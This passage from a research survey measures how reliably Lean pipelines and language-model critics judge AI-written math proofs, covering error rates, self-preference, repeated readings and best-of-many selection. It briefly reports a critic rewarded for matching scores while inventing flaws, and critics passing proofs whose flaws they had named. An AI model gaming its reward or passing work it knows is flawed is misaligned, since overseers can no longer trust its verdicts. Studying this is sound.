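Safe used the estimates to choose among five solutions by Llama 3.1 to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The chosen answer was right 55.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a single solution. A language-model critic that scored the steps reached 58.1%, and combining its scores with the estimates reached 60.0%. Safe's states helped choose better answers, but one could not tell from a failed step whether a particular solution was wrong.

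### Abstaining when too little is proved

Bourigault and colleagues studied when a system should trust Lean's partial results and when it should abstain. They had a language model write 32 solutions to each of 378 problems from MATH-500. Their pipeline grouped solutions with the same final answer, translated the four most common answers into Lean statements, and tried to prove each statement with a fixed set of tactics.

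The models were small. The solver and the main translator each had 7 billion parameters, so the coverage figures say little about what current systems can do. The pipeline proved at least one answer for only 28% of the problems. It considered 1,403 different answers in total:

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 |
| Statement failed to elaborate | 251 |
| Statement elaborated, but no proof found | 271 |
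| Proved | 140 |

None of the searches ran out of time. Many of them should have failed, because each problem has at most one right answer. But the published accuracy figures imply that the pipeline's preferred proved answer was correct for only about 90 problems, while the most common answer was correct for about 340. The pipeline therefore did not accept roughly three-quarters of the correct answers.

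#### High and low coverage

Bourigault and colleagues define a problem's *proved coverage* as the share of its 32 solutions whose answer Lean proved. The proved answer supported by the most solutions was correct 96% of the time when coverage was at least 75%, but only 20% of the time when coverage was below 25%.

The second figure comes from only ten problems. The contrast also has a simpler explanation than Lean's reliability. Coverage can reach 75% only if most of the solutions reached an answer that Lean proved, and popular answers are usually right. A method that ignored Lean and abstained when the solutions disagreed too much was 97% accurate on the 89% of problems it answered, while the Lean-based method was 93% accurate on the 21% it answered. Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is a guarantee about the error rate, not better accuracy.

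The proofs were also often irrelevant. The researchers audited 45 examples and estimated that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. This estimate is rough because one person did the audit and each category contained few examples. For one problem with the answer 129, the Lean statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

#### Why unresolved answers matter

In one problem, the task is to find the side length of a triangle inscribed in a parabola. The correct answer is 16√3, which 88% of the solutions gave, but Lean could not elaborate its translation. Another 3% gave 16, and the translator turned this into the statement 16 = 16, which Lean proved. A system that accepts any proved answer would choose 16.

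Bourigault and colleagues prove that when Lean has proved one answer and left a different one unresolved, no rule that looks only at the record of what Lean did can guarantee that the proved answer is correct. The same record is compatible with either answer being correct. The rule must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The proposition depends on doubt about the translation. If someone knew that the statement for the proved answer was faithful, the proof would establish that answer and rule out its rivals. This is consistent with the proposition, which allows a guarantee to use information from outside Lean's record. Without such information, one can only resolve the rival answer, assume it is wrong, or abstain.

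#### How abstention limits the risk

The proposed system, CovCal, accepts a proved answer only if enough solutions have answers that could be stated in Lean, enough have answers that were proved in Lean, and the proved answer is sufficiently more popular than its strongest unresolved rival. The answer 16 in the triangle problem fails the last test by a wide margin, so CovCal abstains.

To set the thresholds, the researchers tried 125 combinations on 151 problems with known answers. A combination passed if its results implied, with 95% confidence, that at most 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. With 125 combinations, some could pass by chance, so each had to meet a much stricter standard than a single test would. Even a combination with no errors needed at least 49 accepted answers to pass, and the 7-billion-parameter translator produced too few proofs to reach that number. On the main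 split of the data, one of the loosest combinations accepted 35 answers with one error, which could only guarantee an error rate below about 26%. CovCal therefore abstained on everything in all 20 random splits of the data.

With a more specialized translator, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, the pipeline proved an answer for 79% of the problems. CovCal then found acceptable thresholds in 17 of the 20 splits and accepted answers to about 48% of the problems, 98% of which were correct. With the larger 32-billion-parameter version of the translator, the pipeline proved an answer for only 64% of the problems. The larger version's statements elaborated about as often, but the fixed tactics proved fewer of them.

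The 8-billion-parameter translator left fewer problems undecided than the original translator, but it also turned more wrong answers into statements that Lean could prove. With the larger translator, Lean proved 493 different answers to about 299 problems. Each problem has only one correct answer, so at least 194 of the proved answers (39%) were wrong, unless the software counted two forms of the same answer separately. The equivalent minimum for the original translator was 35 of 140 (25%). CovCal's accuracy held up because it abstains when Lean proves conflicting answers and treats unpopular answers as less reliable.

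### Effort and library coverage

The large formalizations of 2026 suggest that failures like these often reflect limited resources. Hales describes how, in September 2025, a system from Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem but needed human help whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Humans set some priorities but wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. The formal proof took 24 days and is 43.1 million lines long.

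The effort of formalizing a proof depends in large part on how much of the mathematics it uses is already in the library. The classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of the original proof. Fermat's Last Theorem took about 100,000 lines per page of Andrew Wiles's 129-page paper. That paper relies on a large body of earlier research, and the AI agents had to formalize whatever they needed of it that Lean's libraries lacked.

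Some of this work reduces the work needed for later projects. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. Other projects can now import the library's definitions and theorems. Most of the Fermat code, by contrast, is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

The Fermat project also shows that a proof can be formalized after early attempts fail. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The later attempt succeeded with a platform that recorded the dependencies between theorems. That attempt used about six billion output tokens, far more than LeanSide could use on a student's homework. But even with a smaller budget, agents in another experiment running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's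 three primes theorem, a major result in number theory, in three days.

These successes do not give a false rejection rate. Companies announce the projects that work, so outsiders do not know how many valid proofs they tried and failed to formalize. Mathematicians already believed both theorems, so it was reasonable to keep trying after a failure. They would have less reason to persist with a new AI-generated argument.

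Persistent difficulty in formalizing a proof can reveal a mistake in published mathematics. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* an issue in a published argument for one of the major theorems in the classification, and their formal proof takes another route. A pipeline that required a faithful version of every published step would have been right to reject that argument, even though the classification theorem is true.

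For well-understood mathematics, most false rejections now look avoidable with enough computing power and a good enough library. More computing power helps less with ambiguous text, because only the author may know what it means. It also does not remove the need to check definitions. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, takes over 10,000 lines because, according to Xena, Mathlib lacks definitions such as the cycle class map. AI can write such code quickly, but someone still has to check that the definitions are correct, and the Hodge conjecture has no proof that could serve as evidence for them.

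## How often critics misjudge written proofs

A critic nearly always returns a verdict, so it avoids most of the failures that leave a formal pipeline without one. To measure how often the verdict is wrong, researchers need proofs that people have graded. Most of the evidence comes from five collections of such proofs, all written by AI models.

The earliest, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, June 2025), draws mostly on high-school competitions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder olympiad problems, as does IMO-GradingBench (IMO stands for International Mathematical Olympiad), from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university courses, and *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) takes lemmas from new research papers.

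| Collection | Graded proofs | Graders | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 | 13 former IMO contestants or national finalists | Correct, with minor omissions allowed |
| Hard2Verify | 200, cut into 1,860 steps | Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees | Every step right and fully justified |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | Olympiad experts | 6 or 7 points out of 7, or only full marks, depending on the study |
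| QEDBench | Over 1,300 | 48 experts with PhD-level training | At least 0.9 out of 1, which allows one small oversight |
| LemmaBench | 44, all accepted by a critic | Mathematicians who referee for journals | Correct in the expert's judgment |

### Both error rates

Some false acceptance and false rejection rates must be calculated from other published figures. In QEDBench, for example, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and failed the other 32.3%. Gonzalez and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all proofs and 38.0% of the flawed ones. Flawed proofs that it passed were therefore 32.3% × 38.0% ≈ 12.3% of the total, and correct proofs that it passed were the remaining 61.8%. That is about 91% of the correct proofs, so GPT-5.2 Pro rejected about 9% of them.

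On Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 judged about 97.5% of correct steps and 43.7% of flawed steps accurately. These figures are calculated from the mean m and harmonic mean h of the two accuracies, which Pandit and colleagues report for each critic. The two accuracies equal m ± √(m(m − h)), and for Claude Sonnet 4, m is 70.6% and h is 60.4%. The higher accuracy is the one for correct steps, because this critic marked most steps as correct.

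The IMO-GradingBench figures come from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026). Grayzel gave every critic a reference solution and counted 6 points or more as a pass.

| Collection | Critic | Flawed items accepted | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEDBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% |
| QEDBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% |
| QEDBench | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% |
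| IMO-GradingBench | Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| IMO-GradingBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| IMO-GradingBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 11% |
| IMO-GradingBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 7% |
| IMO-GradingBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| Hard2Verify (steps) | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Hard2Verify (steps) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| Hard2Verify (steps) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |

All but one of these critics accepted flawed items more often than they rejected correct ones, and the weakest accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 general-purpose language models as critics. As the models got weaker, their accuracy on flawed steps fell towards zero while their accuracy on correct steps rose towards 100%. A low false rejection rate therefore indicates a good critic only if the false acceptance rate is also low.

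The exception, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, erred towards strictness. The ranking of the better critics on IMO-GradingBench is uncertain because Grayzel could afford to run Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 200 of the 1,000 proofs. Only 57 of those 200 were correct, so Opus's 7% is four proofs. In four runs on the same 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs about a hundredth as much per proof as Opus, agreed with the human verdict 83% to 88% of the time.

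QEDBench's false acceptance rates are much higher, partly because of its threshold for a correct proof. Its graders gave 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated mistake and 0.9 to a proof with one small oversight, and only the second counts as correct. A critic that scores near misses slightly too generously will therefore pass many flawed proofs. The critics also had to reply with only a score, so models that do not reason before answering could not work through the proof. But when the researchers let critics write an analysis as well, the critics often described a substantial flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

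DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the QEDBench proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. No other critic came as close to the experts' pass rate, but DeepSeek-V3 did so only because its false rejections partly offset its false acceptances.

### What a single score leaves open

Dekoninck and colleagues report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label. They tested critics on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 scored 89.3%, which means about 31 mistakes. Its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero to 17%, and its false rejection rate anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how those mistakes were split. Accuracy can also make a critic look better than it is when most proofs are flawed. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%.

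The results also depend on the kind of mathematics, as they do for critics of translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 70.9% on 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, compared with 85.4% on the main test.

The best available figures for late 2026 are the critics' balanced accuracies in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). The critics received the theorem and the numbered steps of the proof. Of the 987 proofs used from IMO-GradingBench, only those with full marks, about 30%, counted as correct.

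| Critic | Hard2Verify (whole proofs) | IMO-GradingBench | Sum of the two error rates on IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 29 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 39 points |

A balanced accuracy of 85.4% means that the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 2 × 14.6 ≈ 29 percentage points. The split between them matters a lot to anyone who relies on the accepted proofs. Suppose 30% of the proofs are correct. If Fable 5.1 accepts 5% of flawed proofs and rejects 24% of correct ones, 13% of the proofs it accepts are flawed. If it instead accepts 24% of flawed proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, that share rises to 37%.

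The share of all proofs that a critic accepted would show how its errors divide between false acceptances and false rejections. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that a small critic trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all proofs and had a balanced accuracy of 57.0. Its false acceptance rate must have been about 75% and its false rejection rate about 11%.

The nearest known split for a leading model is Grayzel's for Claude Opus 4.7, at 17% and 7%. Fable 5.1 may not divide its errors in the same proportion, because the two studies used different prompts and pass marks, and Opus 4.7 also had a reference solution. The reference solution may have made little difference, though. Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving critics one changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and judged the gains too small to be significant.

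Differences in method also make it hard to measure progress. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 89.7 for GPT-5 on whole Hard2Verify proofs, higher than any of the 2026 models in the table. Critics probably did not get worse in the meantime. The 2026 study used its own prompt and marked a reply wrong if its software could not parse it, and either choice could have lowered the scores.

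Error rates are even harder to infer from a correlation. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.93–0.96 between its automatic proof grader's scores and expert scores. A grader that gave every proof one point too many would correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass every proof that fell one point short of passing.

### Research-level lemmas

LemmaBench is closer to how mathematicians would want to use a critic, but its human check measures only false acceptance. In September 2025, three models each wrote proofs of lemmas from recent papers and judged their own proofs. Experts then reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs, 10 to 20 per model, and confirmed 83% of those accepted by GPT-5, 80% for DeepSeek-R1 and 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of accepted proofs that were wrong therefore ranged from 17% to 33%, but these estimates are imprecise because the samples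 are so small.

These figures are compatible with a very low false acceptance rate. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its proofs. In a batch of 1,000, that is 123 accepted proofs, of which about 21 would be flawed. If all 877 rejected proofs were also flawed, the false acceptance rate was 21 out of 898, or 2.3%. If half of them were correct, it was about 4.6%. One in six accepted proofs was flawed mainly because few of the proofs were correct, as in the first section's invented batch with 50 correct proofs.

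Nobody reviewed the proofs that the critics rejected, so the false rejection rate is unknown. The expert review is therefore too limited to support Peyronnet and colleagues' conclusion that critics are reliable judges of proofs.

Their later data give reason for doubt. In the April 2026 batch, Gemini 3.1 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas. As a critic, it accepted 83 of these proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 37. The two critics must therefore have disagreed on at least 46 proofs, and by any single standard one critic was wrong each time. So at least one critic misjudged 23 or more of the 120 proofs, or at least 19%. The experts have not graded this batch, so nobody knows which critic was more accurate.

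### Typical mistakes

Critics often accept a step that cites a standard theorem without doing the work needed to apply it. Pandit and colleagues found this in Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model. A proof by Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every real number α that is not an even integer. It cited Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out between consecutive integers, but treated only the case where α is an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3. Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct, while the human annotators objected that it skipped numbers slightly above an even integer and didn't give the estimate needed to use Weyl's theorem.

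In another case the same critic accepted a claim about polynomials that the proof had established at only one point. This is like concluding that x² and x are the same polynomial because they agree at x = 1.

False rejections often start from a correct observation. Peyronnet and colleagues describe a proof in which GPT-5 had to show that a certain map is continuous. The proof chose a neighbourhood V of a point y and remarked that any two points of V are close to each other, in the same sense that each is close to y. This is false in general, because if "close" means less than 1 apart, two points on opposite sides of y can be almost 2 apart. But the proof never used the remark, and deleting it would leave a complete argument. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof. GPT-5, acting as critic, wrote that the main argument was correct and the remark unused, but still rejected the step.

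GPT-5 was judging one step at a time here, as either correct or incorrect. A step containing a false remark is arguably incorrect. The mistake came from the rule that one incorrect step fails the whole proof, whether or not anything depends on that step.

Critics can also penalize a proof for being brief. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored QEDBench proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts accept unstated steps in a routine contour integral, while these critics deduct points for them. The researchers also suspect that some critics mark down correct algorithms written in an unfamiliar form, but their evidence is average scores that were only 0.05–0.07 too low.

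The same critic can be too harsh in one field and too generous in another. Scores were most inflated in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's were 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. Proofs in that field often have to construct something new, and the researchers suggest that critics reward constructions that merely look rigorous.

### Own proofs and confident prose

If critics favour their own proofs, a model that checks its own work will miss more errors than its general error rates suggest. The evidence for such a bias is mixed and is most consistent for Google's Gemini models.

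In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs with 79.4% accuracy and those of three other models with 81–92% accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were also least accurate when judging their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether Gemini, o3 and o4-mini were too lenient with their own proofs.

Hard2Verify reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. Both results suggest that it judges its own proofs more leniently. But GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's proofs than in any other model's, so Gemini may miss more errors in its own proofs partly because they are harder to spot.

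LemmaBench contains a similar pattern. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 accepted four more of its own proofs than of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 accepted 12 more of its own proofs than of Gemini 3.1's, and DeepSeek-R1, the third critic, accepted nine more of GPT-5.5's than of Gemini 3.1's.

Gonzalez and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether critics favor proofs from their own model family, using a regression that controls for the experts' score and each critic's general strictness. Gemini scored its own family's proofs 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude, GPT and DeepSeek scored theirs slightly lower. Even Gemini's bonus is too small to explain much of the overall leniency in QEDBench. A more basic problem with self-checking is that the misunderstanding that produced an error may also prevent the model from noticing it.

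The effect of impressive-looking prose also appears small. Gonzalez and colleagues used the density of mathematical typesetting as a measure of how rigorous a proof looks. It correlated at 0.17 with Qwen 2.5 Max's scores, at 0.16 with Llama 4 Maverick's, and essentially not at all with GPT-5.2 Pro's. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, so dense notation cannot be the main reason Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs. But typesetting is a crude measure of how confident a proof sounds. An unsupported claim can sound confident in plain words, as the appeal to Weyl's theorem did, and this test would not detect it.

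### How reliable the human grades are

Like the labels on translations, the human grades of proofs are sometimes wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people grade about 10% of the Open Proof Corpus, and the two agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each grader errs independently with probability p, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%.

GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 89.3% of the time, almost as often as the graders agreed with each other, and the researchers describe this as human-level judging. If we again assume that judges err independently, GPT-5 was wrong on about 6% of the proofs, and the human grader was wrong in over 40% of their disagreements. This assumption is doubtful because a subtle error that one reader misses is likely to fool others, including language models. If so, both people and critics are wrong more often than their agreement suggests.

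The graders also missed real errors more often than they reported false ones. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked an error, so some proofs labelled correct are flawed. When a critic finds such an error, its correct finding is counted as a false rejection. In the 292-proof test set, a 5% error rate means about 15 wrong labels. If all of these were overlooked errors, 15 of the 105 proofs labelled correct would be flawed, and a perfect critic would appear to have a false rejection rate of 14%.

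Finer grading scales produce more disagreement. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested matched that level of agreement. With a pass mark of 6, the difference between a 5 and a 6 is enough to turn a correct acceptance into a false one.

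#### Different standards of rigour

Some disagreements between critics and experts can come from different grading standards rather than mistakes. A specialist would accept a proof that evaluates an integral by citing the residue theorem, but a student whose course has not yet covered the theorem would lose marks for it. QEDBench has a separate rubric for each situation. Critics graded the proofs under both rubrics, but the experts used only the specialist one.

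GPT-5.2 Pro's scores barely changed between the specialist and course rubrics, and their correlations with the experts' scores were 0.69 and 0.67 respectively. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that instructions about the grading standard have little effect on the model's scores. That is plausible, but nobody graded the proofs by hand under the course rubric, so it is unclear how much the scores should have changed.

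Two studies of IMO-GradingBench used different pass marks, so we can estimate how much the pass mark affects a critic's false acceptance rate. Grayzel counted 34.1% of the proofs as correct, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who required full marks, counted about 30%. Roughly 40 nearly perfect proofs are therefore correct in the first study and flawed in the second. If a critic accepts all 40 of these and 17% of the proofs that are flawed by Grayzel's standard, the same verdicts give it a false acceptance rate of about 22% by the stricter standard.

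Hard2Verify fails any step that lacks a full justification or depends on an earlier mistake, whereas graders for the Open Proof Corpus were told which omissions to forgive. A true but unproved claim could therefore count as a flaw in Hard2Verify and be acceptable in the Open Proof Corpus. A critic that applied the same standard of rigour to both would look lenient on Hard2Verify and harsh on the Open Proof Corpus.

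Sometimes the problem itself is wrong. One QEDBench exercise is to prove that the alternating sum E(n, 0) − E(n, 1) + E(n, 2) − … equals the number of arrangements of the numbers 1 to n that go alternately up and down, where E(n, k) is the number of arrangements in which exactly k numbers are followed by a smaller one. This is false for n = 2, where the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 but there are two alternating arrangements, 12 and 21, or one if the first move must go up. The experts' rubric gives full marks to a proof of a corrected version that treats odd and even n separately. A critic without the rubric could reasonably reject that proof because it doesn't prove the original statement, and this would count as a false rejection in the benchmark.

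## Making critics stricter, and choosing proofs because they pass

Most of the critics in the previous section accepted flawed proofs more often than they rejected correct ones, so an obvious remedy is to make them stricter. If a critic gives scores, its user can raise the pass mark. If it gives only verdicts, the user can run it several times on each proof and accept only the proofs it passes every time. Either change lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

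Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how many attempts there are to choose from. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an AI agent that made one attempt at each software repair task solved 32.5% of them. The figure fell to 25.1% when a language-model verifier discarded the attempts it scored below 0.5, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and nothing replaced them. With at least four attempts per task, Iyengar's planning method chose a strict threshold.

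### Requiring every reading to accept

Suppose that one reading accepts a flawed proof with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability r, and that different readings err independently. A flawed proof passes k readings only if all of them miss the flaw, and a correct proof passes only if none of them objects. The combined rates are therefore:

- False acceptance rate = aᵏ
- False rejection rate = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

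With a = r = 10% and four readings, the false acceptance rate falls to 0.1⁴ = 0.01%, and the false rejection rate rises to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%. Given 300 correct and 700 flawed proofs, one reading accepts 270 correct proofs and 70 flawed ones. Four readings accept about 197 correct proofs and almost certainly no flawed ones.

The gain is much smaller if the readings make the same mistakes. Suppose instead that every reading accepts the same 5% of flawed proofs and rejects the same 5% of correct proofs. Let each reading independently misjudge each of the other proofs with probability 5.3%, which keeps the average error rate at 10%.

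| Readings | False acceptance, independent | False rejection, independent | False acceptance, correlated | False rejection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% | 5.0% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 57% | 5.0% | 38% |

In the correlated case, the false acceptance rate can't fall below 5%, however many readings the user runs. Readings after the second do almost nothing except reject more correct proofs.

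Iyengar's data suggest that real critics are closer to the correlated case. Eight different language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and on average accepted about half of them. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had erred independently at that rate. So a panel of different models does not guarantee independent readings either.

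If errors were independent, majority voting would lower both error rates. With each at 10%, the majority of three readings would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But when Iyengar replaced one judgment with the majority of nine, the judges accepted slightly more wrong MATH-500 answers (53.4%, up from 50.7%) as well as more correct ones. Voting makes the more common verdict even more common. It did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers.

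Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, also found majority voting nearly useless for proofs, and tested the stricter rule instead. In their best version, the critic reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. They ran GPT-5-mini on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. Compared with a single reading, the false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, and the false rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%.

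This is an improvement overall, since the two error rates add up to 33 percentage points instead of 42. The result is also far from the formulas' prediction that seven independent readings, each with the single reading's error rates, would accept 0.05% of the flawed proofs and reject 45% of the correct ones. The comparison is rough because most of the seven readings covered only part of the proof.

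The true false rejection rate may be lower than 15%. When the researchers reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections, they judged that 10 identified a critical error the human graders had missed, 6 identified a minor error, and 4 were nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A strict rule therefore wrongly rejects fewer proofs when the critic is strong, because its objections are more often right.

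### Trying to reduce both errors

Having the critic read the same text repeatedly gives it more chances to object. Three other methods change what the critic reads or how it is trained.

#### Rewriting the proof into blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give a proof the structure of a formal proof but keep it in ordinary mathematical prose. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one block at a time, assuming that the earlier results the block cites are correct. A last stage compares the objections with the original text and discards any that the rewriting caused.

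In one example, an AI-written proof showed that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d, and later used this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewritten proof puts the earlier result right beside the argument that misuses it, which makes the error easier to notice.

Barkallah and colleagues score individual errors instead of whole proofs. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the critic finds, and *precision* is the share of its objections that match a known error. Neither converts directly into the error rates used here, because one objection is enough to reject a proof, whether or not the critic finds its other errors.

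Their hardest test consists of 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for a plain critic using the same model. The difference in recall is about three errors. Only three of the proofs were correct, so the test provides little evidence about false rejection. Further runs raised the block method's recall to 0.71 but barely changed the plain critic's, which suggests that the plain critic kept missing the same errors.

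After eight runs on Hard2Verify, a smaller model found around 90% of the flawed steps with either method, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

As with autoformalization, the model that rewrites a proof can add mistakes or repair real ones. Barkallah and colleagues check each block against the original. They found that without the last stage, which filters the objections, the method did worse than the plain critic.

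#### Giving the critic a reference solution

In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad proofs using correct reference solutions. The model picks the reference solution closest to the proof, divides it into main steps, distributes seven points among them, and grades the proof against that scheme.

They measured agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large differences most. On two sets of AI-written solutions, the best versions raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.73 and from 0.43 to 0.72. With the reference solution alone, kappa reached only 0.42 and 0.55, so much of the gain came from the marking scheme.

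This helps less with accepting and rejecting proofs than the figures suggest. The plain critic could already separate complete solutions from incomplete ones fairly well, and the improvement was mostly in partial credit. Dekoninck and colleagues likewise found earlier that reference solutions barely changed the accuracy of right-or-wrong verdicts. Reference solutions are also unavailable for new theorems.

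#### Checking the critic's objections

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded the critic only for predicting the score, so it could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it described a flaw that wasn't there. To prevent this, they trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the critic's objections were real and justified the score, and made that judgment part of the critic's reward.

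The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate, and there was no measured improvement in either error rate. The 0.96 is also hard to interpret because it came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings the critic had been trained to raise.

Checking objections could still reduce the false rejections that repeated reading causes. The earlier example had four independent readings with 10% error rates. If a second model confirms 90% of real objections and 10% of mistaken ones, and only confirmed objections count, the false rejection rate falls from 34% to 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%. The false acceptance rate rises from 0.01% to 0.19⁴ ≈ 0.13%. These numbers are invented and again assume independence, but they show why checking objections can be a better use of some of the budget than more readings.

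### Many attempts at one problem

AI systems often make many attempts at a problem and keep one that the critic accepts. The proofs the critic has judged so far were not chosen this way.

Suppose that a model makes 50 attempts, all of them wrong, and that the critic accepts each with probability 5%, independently. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The false acceptance rate is 5% per attempt but 92% per problem. The per-problem rate matters to someone who sees only the proof that passed.

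Attempts by one model are rarely independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the critic always accepted the model's usual mistake on 5% of problems and never accepted a flawed proof on the others, 50 attempts would be no more likely than one to get a flawed proof accepted. Real systems probably fall between this case and full independence.

If some attempts are correct, more attempts raise the chance that one passes but do not make the accepted proof more trustworthy. Iyengar shows that if the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, the chance of getting a correct proof cannot exceed one minus the critic's accepted-error rate on that problem. If 2% of the attempts are correct, and the critic has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%, this ceiling is 27%. Fifty attempts would produce at least one accepted proof 97% of the time, but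 the proof picked would usually be wrong.

The number of attempts needed is therefore a warning sign. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck AI solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, when fewer attempts had produced only rejections:

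| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that were flawed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

A long run of failures suggests that the model rarely solves the problem, so correct solutions make up a smaller share of what passes. A second critic would not have fixed this. On the problems that needed 5–8 attempts, the more critical of two language-model judges judged only 24% of the accepted solutions to be flawed, so it must have passed at least half of those that the experts faulted.

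*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same effect in programming, where tests are used in place of a critic. It found that models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances are more often false. If a wrong program does enough harm, the best number of attempts is small, and can be zero, even if we ignore the compute they use.

### Proofs revised or trained to pass

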